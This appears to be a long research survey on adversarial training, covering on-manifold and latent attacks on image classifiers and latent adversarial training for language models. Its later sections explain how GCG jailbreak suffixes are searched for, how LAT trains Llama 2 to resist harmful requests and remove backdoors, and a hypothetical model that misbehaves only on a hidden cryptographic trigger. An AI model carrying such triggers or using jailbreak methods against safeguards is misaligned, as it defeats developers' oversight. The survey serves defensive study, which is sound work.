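T(x; t) is the image after a transformation described by six numbers that control shift, shear, scale and rotation, as in FONTS. A spatial transformer, a component that resamples an image smoothly, makes T differentiable, so the attack can use gradients to find the combination of small changes that the classifier handles worst, whereas ordinary data augmentation picks them at random.

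On the circle, the decoder is a rotation. Rotating (1, 0) by 0.3 radians gives (0.955, 0.296), the same point that the latent attack found. Likewise, these transformations generated the FONTS images, so transformation training and on-manifold training with the true decoder are the same method on that dataset.

This version needs no generator, encoder or stored codes, and setting t to zero returns the original image exactly. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it recovered the improvement in clean accuracy that imperfect VAE-GANs had lost. But it covers only the changes that the developer lists, while the VAE-GAN attack also found others, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. It can also still change an image's correct label, since a large enough rotation turns a 6 into a 9.

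### Searching for pairs of codes

The methods above start from a training image. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) instead describes an attack that searches for two codes, z and z′, whose decoded images are close together but produce very different classifier outputs. Neither image has to be in the training set.

The training objective combines this attack with the ordinary loss:

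min_θ μ · max L(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))) + (1 − μ) · clean loss.

C is the classifier, μ sets the balance, and the maximum is over pairs of codes. The first loss compares the classifier's two answers, so the generated images need no labels. The developer must still choose how far apart the two generated images can be. If every real image lies within a distance r of something the generator can produce, and the attacker's pixel budget is ε, Jalal and colleagues allow a distance of up to 2r + 2ε, which is 4 when r = 0.5 and ε = 1.5. A poor generator has a large r, which lets the attack pick images so far apart that they should get different answers.

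Jalal and colleagues first used a modified version of this attack against the image-cleaning method Defense-GAN. Because a real attacker can't choose both images, this version starts from a given test image x and looks for a code whose decoded image is within the pixel budget of x and fools the classifier. Defense-GAN's cleaning step changes such an image very little because its generator can produce it. At each step, the search averages over 100 random noise samples to allow for small errors in the cleaning.

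The new attack reduced accuracy on MNIST to 3%, using the same budget and defence settings with which Athalye and colleagues' attack had reduced it to 55%. Accuracy was 5% with the settings that Defense-GAN's designers recommended.

On MNIST, Jalal and colleagues started with a PGD-trained classifier. They found 50 pairs of codes, took one gradient step to make the classifier's outputs on each pair more alike, ran five more epochs of PGD training, and repeated the cycle about ten times. Using the pairs more often could make the classifier fit quirks of the generator and drop to chance accuracy. The table shows accuracy under 40-step PGD at two L2 budgets. Training used the smaller budget.

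| Training method | Budget 1.5 | Budget 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.9% | 76.1% |
| TRADES | 91.9% | 69.6% |
| PGD with pairs of codes | 96.3% | 95.2% |

These gains are surprisingly large for about 500 generated pairs. The small drop at the larger budget also suggests gradient masking, and the comparison doesn't include a gradient-free attack to check for it.

On CelebA, where the task was to classify faces as male or female, the search often found pairs that differed in meaningful ways, such as in facial hair or eye width. The share of valid pairs that received different answers fell from 57% before training to 22% afterwards. The trained classifier was also less confident about borderline faces, which is reasonable when the correct answer is unclear.

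### Using the classifier's own features as the code

Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation*, avoid training an encoder by using the features that the classifier computes near its last layer (500 numbers in their MNIST network). They train a decoder to turn these features back into images, then fit a linear boundary between the features of two classes. They shift an image's features towards this boundary, decode the result, and fine-tune the classifier on the new image with the original label. This is still a generator method because the fine-tuning uses decoded images, even though the latent code comes from the classifier's hidden activations.

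The attack moves the latent code in one direction chosen in advance, rather than searching for the worst code within a budget. Longer steps produce more ambiguous images. Some images between a 0 and a 5 were hard even for people to label, and clean accuracy fell as the step size grew.

Fine-tuning gave weak protection against pixel attacks. It raised accuracy on PGD images from 0.6% to 9.4%, and this was an easy test because Zhou and colleagues had computed those images on the original network, not the fine-tuned one. They also report a gain in clean accuracy on MNIST, from 99.1% to 99.3%, but they made the fine-tuning images from test-set pictures, so the gain doesn't show that the network does better on new digits.

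### Returning to the manifold after each step

*On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (Mahler, Berry and colleagues, 2023) uses diffusion maps instead of a neural generator to estimate the shape of a class manifold. Diffusion maps infer a surface from the distances between neighbouring data points. At each attack step, the program computes the classifier's gradient in pixel space, keeps only the part that runs along the manifold, and steps in that direction. Because the manifold curves, this step ends slightly off it, so the program then moves the image to approximately the nearest point on the manifold.

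In the circle example, only the second component of the gradient (−5, 1) at (1, 0) points along the circle. A step of 0.3 in that direction leads to (1, 0.3), and the projection returns the point to the circle at (0.958, 0.287). The process repeats, with no pixel budget, until the classifier makes a mistake.

Mahler and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated pictures of vehicles seen from different angles. The gradient's component along the manifold was several orders of magnitude smaller than the full gradient. For a random direction, that component would be only about 160 times smaller than the whole, because the manifold has two dimensions and each image has 49,152 pixel values. This is better evidence than the right angles in FONTS that a classifier's gradient is closer to perpendicular to the manifold than a random direction would be.

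The attack's results can also be described in terms that people understand. It started from a pickup truck seen from 30 degrees above and ended with a misclassified view from about 39 degrees. The classifier had trained only on views from 10 to 30 degrees, but the manifold estimate included higher ones. Mahler and colleagues acknowledge that such images would not be valid for training the classifier, because making them required data it wasn't supposed to have. They don't report training on any on-manifold images, and they expect real photographs to need further work because a real class rarely varies smoothly in a few known ways.

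### A penalty for leaving the manifold

A developer can also keep the usual pixel budget and merely discourage the attack from leaving the manifold. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, do this for data sets in which some classes have very few images. During training, PGD maximises

L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · d(x + δ), where the size of δ is at most ε.

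The penalty d measures how far the altered image's features are from the class manifold, and λ sets its weight. The features are the numbers the classifier computes just before its final layer. Each class has a small generator that produces feature vectors, which are much easier to learn from a few examples than pictures are. To compute d, the program searches for the code whose generated features are closest to those of the altered image, which adds a short inner loop to every PGD step.

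The generators may learn to produce only the average features of each class. The published training loss pairs each random code with an unrelated real feature vector and minimises the squared distance between that vector and the generator's output. The best solution is to return the class average for every code. The "manifold" for each class would then be a single point, and the penalty would only pull adversarial examples towards the class average.

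Xian and colleagues tested the method on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. The penalty alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.9% to 27.6% overall and from 12.1% to 15.8% on the rare classes. The full method, which also spaces the classes evenly in feature space, reached 34.6% overall and 20.0% on the rare classes.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally*, take the opposite approach. Their attack also stays within the pixel budget, but it does not use the labels and aims to make the features of altered images as different as possible from those of clean ones. They too report higher robust accuracy than ordinary PGD training, on other data sets. An improvement over PGD training therefore does not prove that staying close to the manifold caused it.

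## What does on-manifold training protect against, and what does it miss?

On-manifold adversarial training mainly makes a classifier more accurate on ordinary images. It also gives some protection against changes that a generator can produce, but almost none against PGD attacks on the pixels.

### Better accuracy from few images

Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, averaging five runs at each size. On FONTS, the letters whose manifold they knew exactly, on-manifold training clearly lowered the error rate on unaltered test images, especially when training images were few. Most of this benefit remained when they replaced the true decoder with a VAE-GAN. The gain was substantial on EMNIST but shrank on Fashion-MNIST's clothing and CelebA's faces, which the VAE-GANs reproduced less well.

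An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have appeared in the test set and that the classifier gets wrong. Finding one catches an ordinary mistake early, and training on it resembles collecting more of the hardest images. The search is essential, since random shifts of the latent code did not help. As Stutz and colleagues added training images, the success rate of latent attacks fell together with the test error. The two were closely linked on FONTS and EMNIST and less so on Fashion-MNIST.

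Lower test error barely changed how often PGD attacks on the pixels succeeded at a budget of 0.3, and on-manifold training did not change it either. Against simple fully connected networks, PGD succeeded nearly 100% of the time, regardless of how accurate the network was on unaltered images.

The accuracy gain is largest when images are scarce, which is also when a generator is hardest to train.

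### A test on photographs

Letters and digits have little texture, so Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, built a data set of photograph-like images with a known manifold. They selected 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories, then used the training photographs to train StyleGAN, a GAN that produces realistic images. For each photograph, they searched for the latent code whose output looked most like it and replaced the photograph with that output. The copies lose some fine detail, but the latent code for each is known exactly.

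They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on the copies, with an input budget ε of 4/255 and a latent budget η of 0.02. The table shows accuracy on unaltered copies and under 50-step PGD on either the pixels or the latent codes.

| Training method | Unaltered | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Input-space, 5-step PGD | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| On-manifold, one step | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% |
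| On-manifold, 5-step PGD | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Dual: both 5-step attacks | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

On-manifold training with five steps added 3.4 points of clean accuracy, but under pixel PGD the network classified only about 18 of the 7,200 test images correctly. Input-space training did much better against pixel PGD, but lost 1.4 points of clean accuracy and gave little protection against latent attacks. Even the classifier that did best under latent PGD misclassified nearly three-quarters of the images.

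Testing only with FGSM, the weak one-step pixel attack, would have hidden some of this vulnerability. The network with five-step on-manifold training scored 21.7% under FGSM, which could look like partial robustness.

### The attacker that on-manifold training assumes

On-manifold training prepares a classifier for an attacker who submits only images that the generator can produce from latent codes close to those of real images. An attacker who can edit the image file can ignore both limits.

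On-manifold training can leave a model vulnerable to pixel attacks, as the circle example from the previous section shows. With a loss gradient of (−5, 1), the pixel attack raised the loss by 1.8 and the latent attack by 0.52. Suppose on-manifold training removes the slope along the circle, so that the gradient becomes (−5, 0). The latent attack now raises the loss by only 0.22, but the pixel attack still raises it by 1.5, because the steep slope points away from the circle and the training uses only images on the circle.

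Input-space training has the opposite weakness. The PGD-trained network scored only 7.23% under latent attacks, probably because a small change to the latent code can shift an edge or recolour a large area, which may alter many pixels by more than 4/255.

Protection against latent attacks is still useful, because attackers do search in latent spaces. *Latent Transfer Attack* argues that resizing or cropping the image often defeats pixel noise, which also transfers poorly between different kinds of network. Its method instead changes the image's latent code to fool a substitute classifier, and penalises pixel changes that exceed a budget after decoding.

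But an attacker can use a generator without staying on its manifold. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that adds the difference between two generated images to the original:

x′ = x + G(z₁) − G(z₂).

If each code has k entries, the attacker searches over 2k numbers instead of k, and the resulting image may be one the generator could not produce. The perturbation still tends to look meaningful because both of its parts come from the generator. Training a classifier only on decoded images does not prepare it for this attack.

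### Training against both attacks

Lin and colleagues' dual manifold adversarial training adds the two objectives together:

min_θ E [ max_δ L(θ, G(w) + δ, y) + max_λ L(θ, G(w + λ), y) ],

where w is the StyleGAN code of the image, the size of δ is at most ε, and the size of λ is at most η. The results in the table above are close to the best of both methods. Compared with input-space training, the dual method gains 4.7 points of clean accuracy and 13.3 points under latent PGD, and loses one point under pixel PGD.

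The method makes two adversarial examples from each clean image. One epoch uses 138,960 adversarial examples and, at five steps each, 694,800 attack gradients. Input-space training needs half as many. The latent attack also requires StyleGAN and a latent code for every photograph.

Lin and colleagues also tested attacks that neither half of the training had covered. The fog and snow attacks add weather effects designed to fool the classifier, the elastic attack warps the image, the Gabor attack adds striped noise, and the JPEG attack changes the image's compressed form. They ran these tests on both the copies projected onto StyleGAN's manifold and the original photographs.

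| Attack | Copies: input-space | Copies: dual | Photographs: input-space | Photographs: dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 78.0% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| Pixel PGD | 38.9% | 37.9% | 37.3% | 34.6% |
| Fog | 19.8% | 31.8% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| Snow | 46.4% | 51.2% | 45.9% | 50.6% |
| L2 | 42.0% | 51.4% | 39.7% | 48.4% |
| Elastic | 50.3% | 56.1% | 46.7% | 54.1% |
| Gabor | 50.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% | 45.4% |
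| JPEG | 10.2% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 13.3% |

The gains are largest against fog and L2 attacks and carry over well to the photographs. (Lin and colleagues also report L1 results, but the photograph and copy figures are identical for every adversarially trained network, which looks like a transcription error.) On-manifold training alone also beat input-space training against fog, with 22.4% on the copies, but scored only 5.9% under the L2 attack. Fog changes the whole scene smoothly and is much more like what a generator produces than pixel noise is.

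The supplement to *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* reports that cutting the image-space budget ε from 4/255 to 1/255 raised clean accuracy from 78.0% to 79.8% but reduced accuracy under the L2 attack from 51.4% to 32.3%. Cutting the latent budget η from 0.02 to 0.005 lowered both, to 76.2% and 43.9%. Within this range, training with a stronger latent attack improved every measure except accuracy under the JPEG and Gabor attacks, which hardly changed or varied without a clear pattern. A much larger η would eventually change what the images show.

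Replacing the loss with TRADES, which penalises changes in the prediction, produced a similar trade-off. Adding the latent attack to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 69.9% to 73.2% and accuracy under latent PGD from 8.9% to 26.8%, but lowered accuracy under pixel PGD from 46.1% to 42.6%.

It isn't clear that staying on the manifold causes the gains against unseen attacks. One reviewer of *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) asked whether any second kind of attack, such as rotation, would have helped as much. The experiments with η show that a stronger latent attack helps more than a weak one, but they don't test a different kind of second attack. Settling the question would require training a network on pixel PGD plus either rotations or attacks under another norm, with the same number of adversarial examples.

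The same reviewer pointed out that both methods had trained on StyleGAN's copies. A developer with ordinary photographs would more naturally run input-space training on the photographs themselves, so that comparison matters in practice. The test photographs also come from the same collection as StyleGAN's training data, which makes them a fairly mild test of whether the benefit holds away from the manifold.

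### Detecting AI-generated images

On-manifold training is particularly well suited to detectors of AI-generated images. Such a detector has to recognise whatever a generator produces, so the generator's range is exactly the set of images that matters. The attack also can't change the true label, because every image from the generator is AI-generated, whatever its latent code, so the developer doesn't need a separate generator for each class or a small latent budget.

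Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, started with detectors trained on real photographs and images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Such detectors often fail on images from other generators. The latent code here is the random noise the diffusion model starts from. The researchers kept the text prompt fixed and adjusted this noise by gradient descent for up to 100 steps, stopping once the detector classified the finished image as more likely to be real than generated. They collected six such images for each of 1,000 prompts.

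They added these 6,000 images, labelled as generated, to the training data and fine-tuned a detector based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The detector's average accuracy on test sets from eight generators rose from 79.19% to 94.63%. On images from BigGAN, an older GAN, it rose from 57.5% to 97.3%. Similar fine-tuning on images altered by pixel attacks reached at most 83.49%, so fine-tuning alone is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

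This is a gain in ordinary accuracy on new kinds of image, as Stutz and colleagues' explanation would predict. The detector also became harder to fool in latent space. When Zhou, He and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 prompts, it succeeded 75% of the time on the original detector and 25% on the new one. The attack changed only the starting noise, so these results don't show whether the new detector resists edits to the pixels of a finished image.

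The benefit varied a lot between networks and data sets. A ResNet-50 detector improved by only four points on average, and its accuracy on the test set for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator used to train it, fell from 99.3% to 84.1%. The best CLIP detector reached 66.1% accuracy on Chameleon, a collection of images found online. It correctly classified 90% of the real images but only 34% of the generated ones.

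The comparison with pixel attacks is also only weak evidence about full PGD adversarial training, because the researchers computed both kinds of adversarial image on the original detector. PGD training makes new ones as the weights change.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

PGD training usually lowers clean accuracy, while on-manifold training can raise it. Researchers have disputed since 2018 whether the drop in accuracy from PGD training is unavoidable.

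Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that robustness and accuracy trade off for a simple kind of data. Their data resemble Tramèr and Boneh's example of conflicting norms, which has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. In that example, adding up the weak features gave the right label about 98% of the time, but only about 2% of the time after an attacker shifted each weak feature by 0.04.

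If the strong feature matches the label 90% of the time, a classifier that uses only this feature is right 90% of the time, with or without the attack. The developer must choose between this robustness and higher clean accuracy.

Stutz and colleagues reply that this attacker changes the true label. A typical positive example has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that add up to 200. The attack changes that sum to −200. If the two classes are equally common, an example with these values is about 330 times as likely to be negative as positive, even though its strong feature is still +1. "Negative" is therefore the best possible guess, and under Stutz and colleagues' definition, the altered input is not an adversarial example.

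They acknowledge that their reply depends on this definition, which takes the true label from the statistics of the data. For photographs, however, people usually decide the label. If the strong feature is the shape of a cat and the weak features are faint textures, a person will still see a cat after the attack, so the classifier's answer is wrong and the trade-off remains.

The distance between classes gives another reason to think the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is avoidable. If any two images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, an image perturbed by at most ε is still closer to its original than to any image of another class. A classifier that always chose the class of the nearest real image would therefore be both accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that the classes in four image data sets are separated by much more than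 the usual perturbation budgets, and proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists for data separated in this way.

But that classifier needs to know about every possible real image, and a developer has only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the difficulty lies in using such a sample to learn a robust classifier that works on new images. Stutz and colleagues' results on FONTS fit this view. A PGD-trained ResNet-13 matched the clean accuracy of a normally trained one when it had roughly one and a half to two times as much training data. They attribute the need for extra data to the noise patterns that the network must learn to resist in addition to learning the task.

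They also found that more training data improved a network's clean accuracy without making it less robust. This is weaker evidence against a trade-off, because PGD already fooled many of the ordinary networks almost every time, so their robustness could not have fallen much further.

### What low-dimensional data make possible

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022) proved in *Adversarial robustness for latent models* that the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy can fade when data lie on a low-dimensional manifold. In their model, a matrix W maps each data point's k hidden numbers to d observed numbers, such as pixels. The attacker can change the observed numbers in any direction, including off the manifold.

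They study the boundary risk, the share of inputs that a classifier gets right but that an attacker can turn into mistakes. When two classes of hidden numbers follow normal distributions with different means and W is the whole mapping, their proof bounds this risk for the most accurate possible classifier:

boundary risk ≤ ε / (√(2π) · σ),

where ε is an L2 budget and σ is the smallest amount by which W stretches any direction of the hidden space. In a simple case, σ equals √(d/k). With 100 observed numbers for every hidden one and ε = 1, at most 4% of inputs are correctly classified but vulnerable. Intuitively, the signal is spread over so many pixels that a small L2 change can't cancel much of it.

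The same reasoning gives a weaker guarantee against L∞ attacks, because an attacker who can change every pixel can make a larger total change as the number of pixels grows. In the simple case, the bound becomes ε√k/√(2π), which doesn't shrink when d increases. The general theorem covers L∞ attacks only if W stretches the hidden space enough to offset the larger total change.

Low-dimensional structure does not protect every classifier. Javanmard and Mehrabi show that a classifier that uses only the first observed number stays vulnerable however large d becomes. They also prove that adversarial training can find a suitable linear classifier even when the defender does not know the manifold, but a deep network trained on photographs is a much harder case.

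Their MNIST experiment used generated digits so they could calculate the most accurate classifier exactly. They fitted simple statistical models to the 0s and 6s and produced images from 1, 10 or 100 hidden dimensions. In one example for each number of dimensions, the classifier failed at L2 budgets of 22.6, 11 and 7 respectively. Robustness in these examples fell as hidden dimensions were added, as the theory predicts. But the attacks came from a separate neural network, and a white-box attack might have succeeded with smaller changes.

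### A mismatch of dimensions

Existing image classifiers are far from using this low-dimensional structure. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) compared the images that a network confidently assigns to a class with real images of that class. For CIFAR-10, they started from random noise many times, each time following the gradient until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 90%. They then measured how many dimensions the resulting images spread over.

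Their main measure is the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance of the images along one of their principal directions. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If almost all the variation is in one direction, it is close to 1.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real images of one class it was about 10, and another method of estimating dimension gave about 20. The network therefore classifies images as "cats" along almost every direction of image space, and most of these images look like noise to people. On ImageNet, the figures were more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for real images.

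Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If a network's "cat" region extends through nearly all of image space, any picture of a dog is close to some part of it. In their simplified model, the expected squared distance from a random image to a region of dimension d is about (3,072 − d)/6, plus a term for the region's limited size. The total is about 500 for a region with few dimensions and about 50 for one with all 3,072.

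Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy went with lower dimension. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250. In one with 71% robust accuracy, the ratio varied by class. It was lowest for deer (80), dog (133) and horse (140), and images sampled for those classes looked recognisable.

The correlation does not show that high dimension causes the weakness. The measurement starts from noise that already varies in all 3,072 dimensions. A network that is easy to push towards a class needs only a slight change to that noise to become confident, so the final images keep most of the variation and the measured dimension is almost automatically high. The comparison with people is also indirect, because it uses photographs from a data set instead of testing what people recognise, and people can also identify a cat in a drawing or a noisy photograph.

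The result helps explain why on-manifold training fails against pixel attacks. Stutz and colleagues' latent attack could change an image in only ten directions, and even StyleGAN's codes describe a small part of image space. Training on decoded images gives the network no examples from the rest of that space. Salvatore and colleagues also note that leaving the manifold can't fully explain adversarial examples, since Stutz and colleagues found some on it. All 18 networks in Salvatore and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison came from RobustBench's list of models for L∞ attacks, so the comparison doesn't show whether dual training would lower the dimension further than PGD training does.

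## How does training on perturbed hidden activations work, and what must be known for it?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's own hidden activations, so it doesn't need the generator of realistic inputs that on-manifold training requires. Researchers first used it on image classifiers, but since 2024 most of the work has been on language models, whose inputs are much harder to perturb than images.

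### Moving the perturbation inside the model

Cut a model in two at one of its layers, with f for the part before the cut and g for the part after it. PGD training perturbs the input x, whereas LAT perturbs the hidden activations f(x):

min_θ E [ max_δ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], where the size of δ is at most ρ.

The weights θ include those of both parts. The activation budget ρ is in the units of the activations, so a ρ of 0.1 is not comparable to an ε of 0.1.

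LAT can use PGD to search for the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss. The program computes f(x) once, then repeatedly adjusts δ using gradients backpropagated through g. If f is the first 4 of 32 layers, each attack step skips an eighth of the layers. The program then holds δ fixed and updates the weights, as in PGD training.

### Why language models invite this

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, an open-weight model used in several of the experiments below, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A language model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. An attacker can compute a gradient for the embedding, but a small step along it leads to a list that belongs to no token, and rounding to the nearest token usually restores the original one.

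Attackers who want real text therefore have to search for it. Their usual aim is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a common automated attack, appends a string of tokens to the request. It uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, then runs the model on the candidates to see which one helps most. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible values.

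Running such a search inside a training loop takes a lot of compute. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) counted the forward and backward passes for several ways of training Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests. Compared with training without an attack, R2D2, which trains on GCG attacks, needed 6,558 times as many passes, and their own method, which includes LAT, needed nine times as many. The gap in GPU hours was much smaller, but R2D2 still used about 36 times as many as their method.

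Hidden activations are ordinary real numbers, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels.

### One targeted training step

Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the residual stream. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each token has a list of numbers, and every layer adds an update to that list. These running totals are the residual stream. In the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion weights and 32 layers, each token's list has 4,096 entries, so an attack on a 50-token prompt can change 204,800 numbers at each layer.

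Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a refusal c, and a harmful answer r. Sheshadri and colleagues generated all three with other models, using Mistral-7B for the requests, Llama 2 for the refusals, and Zephyr-7B, which rarely refuses, for the harmful answers.

1. Add a perturbation δ to the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, only at the positions of the prompt's tokens.
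2. Compute the attack loss, −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c)), where P is the probability that the perturbed model gives an answer. This loss is low when the harmful answer is likely and the refusal is unlikely.
3. Change δ to lower the attack loss. If its L2 size at any layer exceeds that layer's budget, shrink it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of PGD steps.
5. Keep δ in place and compute the defence loss, −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r)), which is the attack loss with the two answers swapped.
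6. Remove δ and compute a loss on ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of harmless dialogues.
7. Update the weights to lower the sum of the losses from steps 5 and 6.

The attack does not perturb the completion's positions because step 2 scores the harmful answer there, while step 5 scores the refusal. A perturbation tuned to the harmful answer's tokens would make little sense when applied to the refusal's tokens.

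Suppose each answer is a single token. Before the attack, the model refuses with probability 0.90 and gives the harmful answer with probability 0.05, so the attack loss is 5.30 and the defence loss is 0.16. PGD finds a perturbation that changes these probabilities to 0.30 and 0.60, which lowers the attack loss to 0.87 and raises the defence loss to 2.12. The weight update then pushes the refusal's probability back up while the perturbation is still present.

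Without step 6, the model could lower its loss by refusing everything. This step can either train the model to reproduce the answers in the UltraChat conversations or use the KL divergence to keep its predictions close to those of the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results from the KL version, which doesn't depend on UltraChat's answers being as good as the model's own.

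The same procedure works with other losses. The experiments on removing backdoors used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, and the attack used the same loss with the preference reversed. In the experiments on removing knowledge, the attack made the model more likely to reproduce the text it was supposed to forget.

### The untargeted version

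Casper and colleagues, in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the simpler objective given at the start of this section. Their attack raises the loss on the correct output y without targeting a particular wrong output. They perturbed one layer in each model: the last one before pooling in an image classifier, layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier, and layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2.

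Untargeted attacks suit image classifiers, where any wrong label is a failure, better than language models, which can depart from a refusal in many more ways, most of them harmless. An untargeted perturbation could lower the probability of "I can't help with that" by making the model produce gibberish, and training would then teach the model not to produce gibberish. A targeted attack has to find activations that lead to the harmful answer. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two on Llama 3, training with untargeted attacks worked about as well as training with targeted ones against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

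### What LAT assumes about the attacker

Casper and colleagues use perturbed activations to represent the effects that an unforeseen input, such as a new kind of attack or a backdoor trigger, would have inside the model. The activation budget does not describe a real attacker, since LAT isn't meant to stop anyone from changing the activations directly.

The idea came from alignment researchers who worried about models that pass every test a developer can devise but could still misbehave. Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) describes a hypothetical model that misbehaves only when its input contains the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Nobody can write that input, but the model must represent internally whether the solution is present, and an adversary with access to the activations could change that representation directly. The developer could then train the model to behave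 well even when its activations indicate that the solution is present.

Jermyn's proposal is one form of relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary may search for "pseudo-inputs" instead of complete inputs. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) relays Paul Christiano's two conditions for these pseudo-inputs. The model must still be able to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and if it behaves badly on any, the adversary must be able to find one of those easily. A larger activation budget makes the second condition easier to meet but the first harder. With no limit, the adversary always wins, since, as Jermyn points out, it could force a model to say "kill" by pushing the last layer's activations towards that word.

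Training on perturbed hidden activations requires the developer to know less about the attacker than PGD training does, but more about the behaviour. The untargeted form requires only examples of correct behaviour. The targeted form also requires examples of the bad behaviour, which can be approximate, but not the prompts that cause it. In the backdoor experiments, for example, the harmful text came from a separate data set, not from the backdoored models.

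The developer also has to choose the layers and the perturbation budget, and may use some knowledge of attacks to do so. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and picked one by comparing clean and robust performance. They found LAT sensitive to this choice and could not offer a principled way to choose the perturbation size. Sheshadri and colleagues, who also searched over budgets, report that the data set, layers and budget made a considerable difference. A developer with no attacks to test against can still train with LAT but has little basis for these choices.

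### When do perturbed activations cover perturbed inputs?

Even if PGD can't make g fail anywhere near f(x), a small change to x may still make the model fail if f turns it into a large change in the activations.

Suppose a model has one input number and two activations, f(x) = (2x, 0), so that x = 0.5 gives activations (1, 0). An attacker with an input budget of 0.1 can choose any x from 0.4 to 0.6, which moves the first activation anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. The activation budget has to be 0.2 to cover this range.

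With a budget of 0.1, training would test only first activations from 0.9 to 1.1, which correspond to inputs from 0.45 to 0.55. Suppose g's output is correct whenever the first activation is above 0.85. It passes every test, but an input of 0.4 gives an activation of 0.8 and a wrong output.

A budget of 0.2 closes this gap but also allows activations that no input can produce. For example, the point (1, 0.2) is within the budget, although this model's second activation is always zero. Suppose g computes the score a + 3b − 0.7 from activations a and b, and answers correctly when the score is positive. At (1, 0) the score is 0.3, and the worst allowed input lowers it only to 0.1, so the model is robust. The worst perturbation of size 0.2 lowers it to about −0.33, mainly by making b negative. LAT would then train the model to correct a mistake that no input can cause, possibly making it less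 accurate on real inputs.

Robustness to perturbed activations therefore implies robustness to perturbed inputs if two conditions hold:

- No allowed change to the input moves the activations by more than ρ.
- g gives the right output at every point within ρ of f(x).

If f stretches distances near x by a factor of at most K, the first condition holds whenever ρ ≥ Kε. In the example, K is 2. The reverse implication fails because the model with score a + 3b − 0.7 resists every allowed input but not every allowed perturbation of its activations.

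LAT doesn't guarantee either condition. The first can fail because K is usually unknown and may be large. For example, ten layers that each double distances together multiply them by 1,024. Training can also change K. If f became (20x, 0) and g divided its input by 10, the model would give the same outputs as before, but an activation budget of 0.2 would now cover input changes of only 0.01. The second condition can fail because PGD may miss the worst perturbation.

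The first condition hardly makes sense for jailbreaks. An attacker may rewrite the whole request or append a hundred tokens, so there is no ε to multiply by K. The attacker's prompt can also have a different number of tokens from the one whose activations the developer perturbed. Developers who use LAT against jailbreaks can therefore only hope that unknown prompts cause failures through some of the same internal states that the perturbations reach.

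### How large should the perturbation be?

If the perturbation budget is too small, the adversary may be unable to trigger a hidden switch in the model. A commenter on Jermyn's post gives the example of an activation that is very large when the model has seen the cryptographic solution and very small otherwise. An adversary that can make only a small change to each activation can't flip this switch directly. It would have to find a combination of changes at earlier layers that turns the switch on, which might be as hard as solving the cryptographic problem. The commenter suggests capping the total change instead, so that the adversary can apply all of it to one activation.

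Later experiments limit the L2 size of the perturbation. Changing 10,000 activations by 0.1 each has an L2 size of 10, as does changing one activation by 10, so a limit of 10 allows either. But if the switch needs a change of 50, a perturbation within that limit still can't flip it.

Real prompts can give a rough idea of the distances involved. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) tested Llama 2 13B on 100 questions, each with ten paraphrases. Halfway through the network, the paraphrase that got the worst answer was usually further from the original than paraphrases typically are from each other. This distance correlated modestly (0.36) with the drop in answer quality. Still, a perturbation budget based on the average paraphrase would probably exclude many of the paraphrases that get bad answers.

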